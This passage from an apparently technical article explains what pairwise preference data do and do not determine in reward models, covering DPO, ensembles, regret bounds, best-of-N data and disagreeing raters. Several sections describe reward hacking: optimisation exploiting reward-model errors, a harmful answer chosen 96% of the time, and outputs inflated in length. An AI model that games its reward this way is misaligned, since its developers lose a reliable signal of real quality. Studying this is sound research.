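In the first row, both answers to the first prompt score higher than both answers to the second prompt, but in the second row they score lower. In general, adding any constant C(x) to all scores for prompt x doesn't change the probability of any label, so with 10,000 prompts there are at least 10,000 constants that the labels don't determine.

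None of this affects the choice between answers to a given prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions lead to the same trained model. Training usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model π_ref. The best policy is then

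π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the two answers to each prompt equally often, the trained model picks a over b and c over d 95% of the time under any row of the table.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this freedom to do without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in every comparison, so developers can fit the language model directly to the labels. The resulting model implies a reward of about 0.06 for a and c and −0.24 for b and d. This reward omits the true difference of 0.5 between the prompts, but the omission doesn't affect the model's choices.

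This argument assumes that the model doesn't influence which prompt it gets. But in a conversation, its first reply affects what the user writes next. Suppose two equally good first replies each lead to a different prompt in the table, and the model maximises the sum of rewards over both turns. Under the true rewards, it should choose the reply that leads to the first prompt, where it can get a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.4, but under the rewards in the second row it would choose the other reply.

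### Comparing scores across prompts

The constants also matter when a developer selects answers for further training by keeping only those that score above 0.5. Using the scores in the first row of the table, the developer would keep a and b. Using the second row, they would keep all four answers, and using the third, none. Average scores from different sets of prompts have the same problem. The average scores of two language models tested on the same prompts can be compared, because the constants cancel.

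These arbitrary constants cause trouble even within a single prompt when developers combine several reward models. Suppose one model scores two answers 0.9 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.2 and 0.4. If each answer is given the lower of its two scores, the second answer ranks higher, with 0.4 against 0.2. Adding 1 to both of the second model's scores fits the labels equally well, but then the first answer ranks higher, with 0.9 against 0.6. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes medians and minimums meaningless. They add a small penalty in training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, as in the third row of the table. This puts different reward models on a common scale for each prompt, but it doesn't show which prompt has the better answers. Labels that judge a single answer, for example as factual or not,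 don't leave a constant undetermined.

Comparing answers to different prompts would connect the prompts to each other. If labellers have already connected the answers within each of n prompts, n − 1 well-chosen comparisons between prompts are enough to leave only one undetermined constant for the whole dataset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends such comparisons because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so labellers should make fewer mistakes. But someone would have to decide what "better" means for answers to unrelated prompts, such as a good recipe and a mediocre proof.

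An assumption about the form of the reward can also link prompts. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and politeness, weights learned from one prompt apply to all the others. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, has the same value for both answers, so the labels contain no information about its weight.

### Answers that nobody sampled

A prompt has far more possible answers than anyone could label. The reward model scores all of them, and training searches for the answers with the highest scores. Those scores may be high only because the reward model is wrong.

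Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models trained on the same labels can differ. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per size. On new comparisons of the same kind as the training data, the 25 largest models for each task were almost equally accurate. Their accuracy averaged 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for chatbot replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

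However, when the reward models picked the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Some of these disagreements could have been between equally good answers, but models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen answers significantly lower than the model that chose them did. As reinforcement learning moved the language model further from its starting point, the reward models agreed less on how to rank its outputs.

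Averaging the scores of five reward models helped. In the summary task, when a single reward model was used to select summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the original language model's output 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with the average score of five models fine-tuned with different seeds, and to 90% with five models pretrained with different seeds. But all the models in an ensemble could make the same mistake. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, summaries doubled in length, and about half of the chatbot's replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data.

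*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) extends this work with a theory of when ensembles help. It bounds the difference in expected reward between two trained models by the distance between the rewards they were trained on. Averaging unbiased reward models gives a reward closer to the true one, but errors that all members share remain. For example, if each model's error combines an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total is 0.5 for one model and 0.35 for an average of five, and it never falls below 0.3 however many models are averaged. This calculation does not account for training, which steers the language model towards answers that exploit errors in the reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that covariance is not a complete model of adversarial optimisation.

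### Low training error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024; ICML 2025) that if the data cover every possibility, a small enough average error in the learned reward function guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy loses little true reward. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward function with that error leads to high regret.

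For example, suppose that for one prompt, ordinary answers have a true reward of 0, a harmful answer has a true reward of −1, and the harmful answer makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model that scores every ordinary answer correctly but gives the harmful one +1 has an average error of 0.002. A language model that maximises this score always gives the harmful answer, so its true reward is 1 lower than that of an ordinary answer, which is the entire range of the true rewards.

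To rule this out, the average error must be small compared with the probability of the rarest answer. If every answer has probability at least p in the data and the average error is ε, no single choice based on the learned reward can lose more than ε/p. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ possible answers of 100 tokens, so p is less than 10⁻⁴⁶⁹, and no achievable training error makes ε/p small enough to be a useful guarantee.

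Fluri and colleagues show that the problem can persist when training penalises distance from a reference model. If the reference model gives the harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the trained model gives it 96% of the time. Doubling β reduces this to 13%. Choosing the best of 16 samples is even safer in this example, because only 1.6% of such sets contain the harmful answer.

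A useful guarantee therefore has to limit which reward functions the network can represent. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* does this with a number called the connectivity degree, λ. It measures how far apart two reward functions are by the average squared difference between their predicted leads. λ is the smallest ratio of this average on the training comparisons to the same average on the test comparisons, over all pairs of functions the network can represent. The error on test comparisons is then at most the training error divided by λ. If two of these functions agree on all the training comparisons but not on the test comparisons, λ is zero and the bound doesn't limit the test error.

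### What best-of-N data reveal

Developers often create preference data by sampling N answers to a prompt, having a person or program pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (May 2026) works out which reward function a Bradley-Terry fit would recover from unlimited data of this kind.

It builds on Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, who show that Bradley-Terry fits such data exactly when the chosen and rejected answers are statistically independent given the prompt. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of how often an answer appears as the chosen one divided by how often it appears as the rejected one, plus a constant for each prompt. If the rejected answer is an independent draw from the original distribution, this gives

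r(x, y) = log(P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x)) + c(x)

where P_base is the probability of sampling the answer once and P_best is its probability of being the best of N. Better answers always get higher scores, provided there are no ties. The sizes of the gaps, however, depend only on the order of the answers, N and the sampling probabilities.

Suppose a, b, c and d are now equally likely answers to a single prompt:

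| Lead | True | Learned, N = 2 | Learned, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| b over c | 0.2 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| c over d | 0.3 | 1.10 | 2.71 |

If the true rewards of a, b, c and d were 100, 2, 1 and 0, the learned leads would be the same. A developer who used those leads to choose between b for certain and a coin toss between a and d would always choose b, although the coin toss has an average reward of 50 and b has a reward of only 2.

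In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same N samples as the chosen one, and is either picked at random or the worst of them. The chosen answer then always beats the rejected one and, as with any unanimous comparisons, no reward fits best unless the scores are limited. With a limit, the learned leads approach those from independent sampling as N grows. The remaining difference is at most proportional to 1/(N − 1) if the rejected answer is picked at random, and shrinks exponentially with N if it is the worst.

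The gaps depend on which answers were sampled, so developers can adjust them by changing the sample. One answer's lead over another grows faster with N when more of the sampled answers fall between them. In an experiment on harmlessness data, adding low-scoring answers to the samples improved the reward model's accuracy, while adding high-scoring answers substantially reduced it.

### Raters who disagree

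Most datasets combine labels from many people without recording who gave which label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 50:50 split can mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives an example in which half the raters have feature weights β and the other half −β, so every comparison splits evenly, whatever β is.

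Comparisons may not determine even the average reward across raters. Suppose 75% of raters give one answer a reward 1 higher than the other's, and the rest give it a reward 4 lower. It wins 55% of comparisons, although its average reward is 0.25 lower. It would also win 55% if every rater gave it a reward 0.21 higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't, in general, determine how answers rank by average reward.

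What a Bradley-Terry fit does recover is the ranking by Borda count, which is how often an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved this for raters who differ in ways the data don't record. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three equally large groups who judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
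| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the fitted model ranks it first. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general problem as giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers sample, even with unlimited data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three answers have average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4. The fitted reward ranks the second answer above the first if the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but below it if the third makes up 4%. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions, and found that changing the sampling could alter the ranking in 306 of them and the top choice in 136.

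Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that one comparison per person is enough to find the average. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that comparisons can point in every direction of feature space, and that each person's weights form a vector of length 1. The average of all the directions a person prefers then points along that person's weights and has the same length for everyone, so averaging across people reveals the average weights. This result depends heavily on the assumption about length, which rules out differences in how strongly people care. Those differences caused the error in the summary example.

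One comparison per person still isn't enough to determine how much people's weights vary, but two per person are enough to determine the entire distribution. A single choice among three answers can be enough too. Suppose half the raters give short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 3 and 6, and the other half give them 0, −3 and −6. The raters split evenly on every pair, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But given all three summaries, they pick the medium one only 5% of the time, while indifferent raters would pick it 33% of the time.

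Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that such choices identify the distribution of weights if the reward is linear in known features and the features vary enough. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result without features, for utilities that follow a joint normal distribution. Comparisons of pairs are consistent with infinitely many patterns of correlation, while choices among three determine the averages and correlations up to a shift and a rescaling. A choice among three provides more information because it shows that the same person preferred one answer to both others. Splitting it into two anonymous pairs loses that link.

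Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if anonymous comparisons come from exactly two groups of Bradley-Terry raters, the pair frequencies determine both groups' rewards except in rare special cases, such as two equal groups with opposite preferences. The usual dataset has two answers per prompt, but determining both groups' rewards requires at least five, because four answers give only six frequencies for seven unknowns (three reward differences for each group and the groups' relative size).

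Other kinds of labels can separate the causes of disagreement. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) distinguish random answers, lasting differences between people, and cases where a rater has no preference but must choose anyway. All three can produce a 50:50 split. Asking the same people twice reveals lasting differences, because people with such differences disagree with each other more often than with themselves. Letting raters abstain shows how often they have no preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to measure how strong raters' preferences are, which makes it possible to estimate the average reward from anonymous choices.

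If one rater from every group labels each pair, the pairs on which they all agree are enough to find the groups' average reward. For Bradley-Terry raters, the odds that they all choose the first answer rather than all choosing the second are e raised to the sum of their reward differences between the two answers. Shirali and colleagues tested this on chatbot data with three simulated groups that preferred answers of different lengths. The learned reward matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. The method discards every pair on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no loss function of the type used in DPO can use those pairs and still guarantee finding the best policy.

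### What architecture and pretraining fill in

If the scores for different prompts were unrelated, a reward model could only guess on new prompts and would be right half the time. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the largest single reward model judged about 79.5% of new summary comparisons correctly. Shared weights and pretraining evidently let the model rank many answers to new prompts correctly, at least when those answers resemble the ones in the data.

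How a network computes the reward affects how it scores answers that the comparisons don't cover. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model that reads its score from the network's internal representation with the reward implied by a language model's own probabilities, as in DPO. Even when both start from the same language model and use the same data and loss function, the implied reward generalises worse, especially to unfamiliar kinds of data, because it relies more on superficial features of individual tokens. So although DPO can represent every class of equivalent rewards, it doesn't generalise from limited data in the same way as a separate reward model.

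Pretraining also contributes preferences that the labellers never expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score one-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models based on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". An earlier study compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. One gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the other to variations of "Love".

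Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words before any reward training. They then trained their own reward models with identical settings, varying the source and amount of preference data, and the difference was surprisingly durable. One-word answers are unlike the full replies that labellers usually compare, so this test mainly shows what a reward model does where the labels provide little guidance. In such cases, the choice of Llama or Gemma as the starting point partly determines which values the model rewards.
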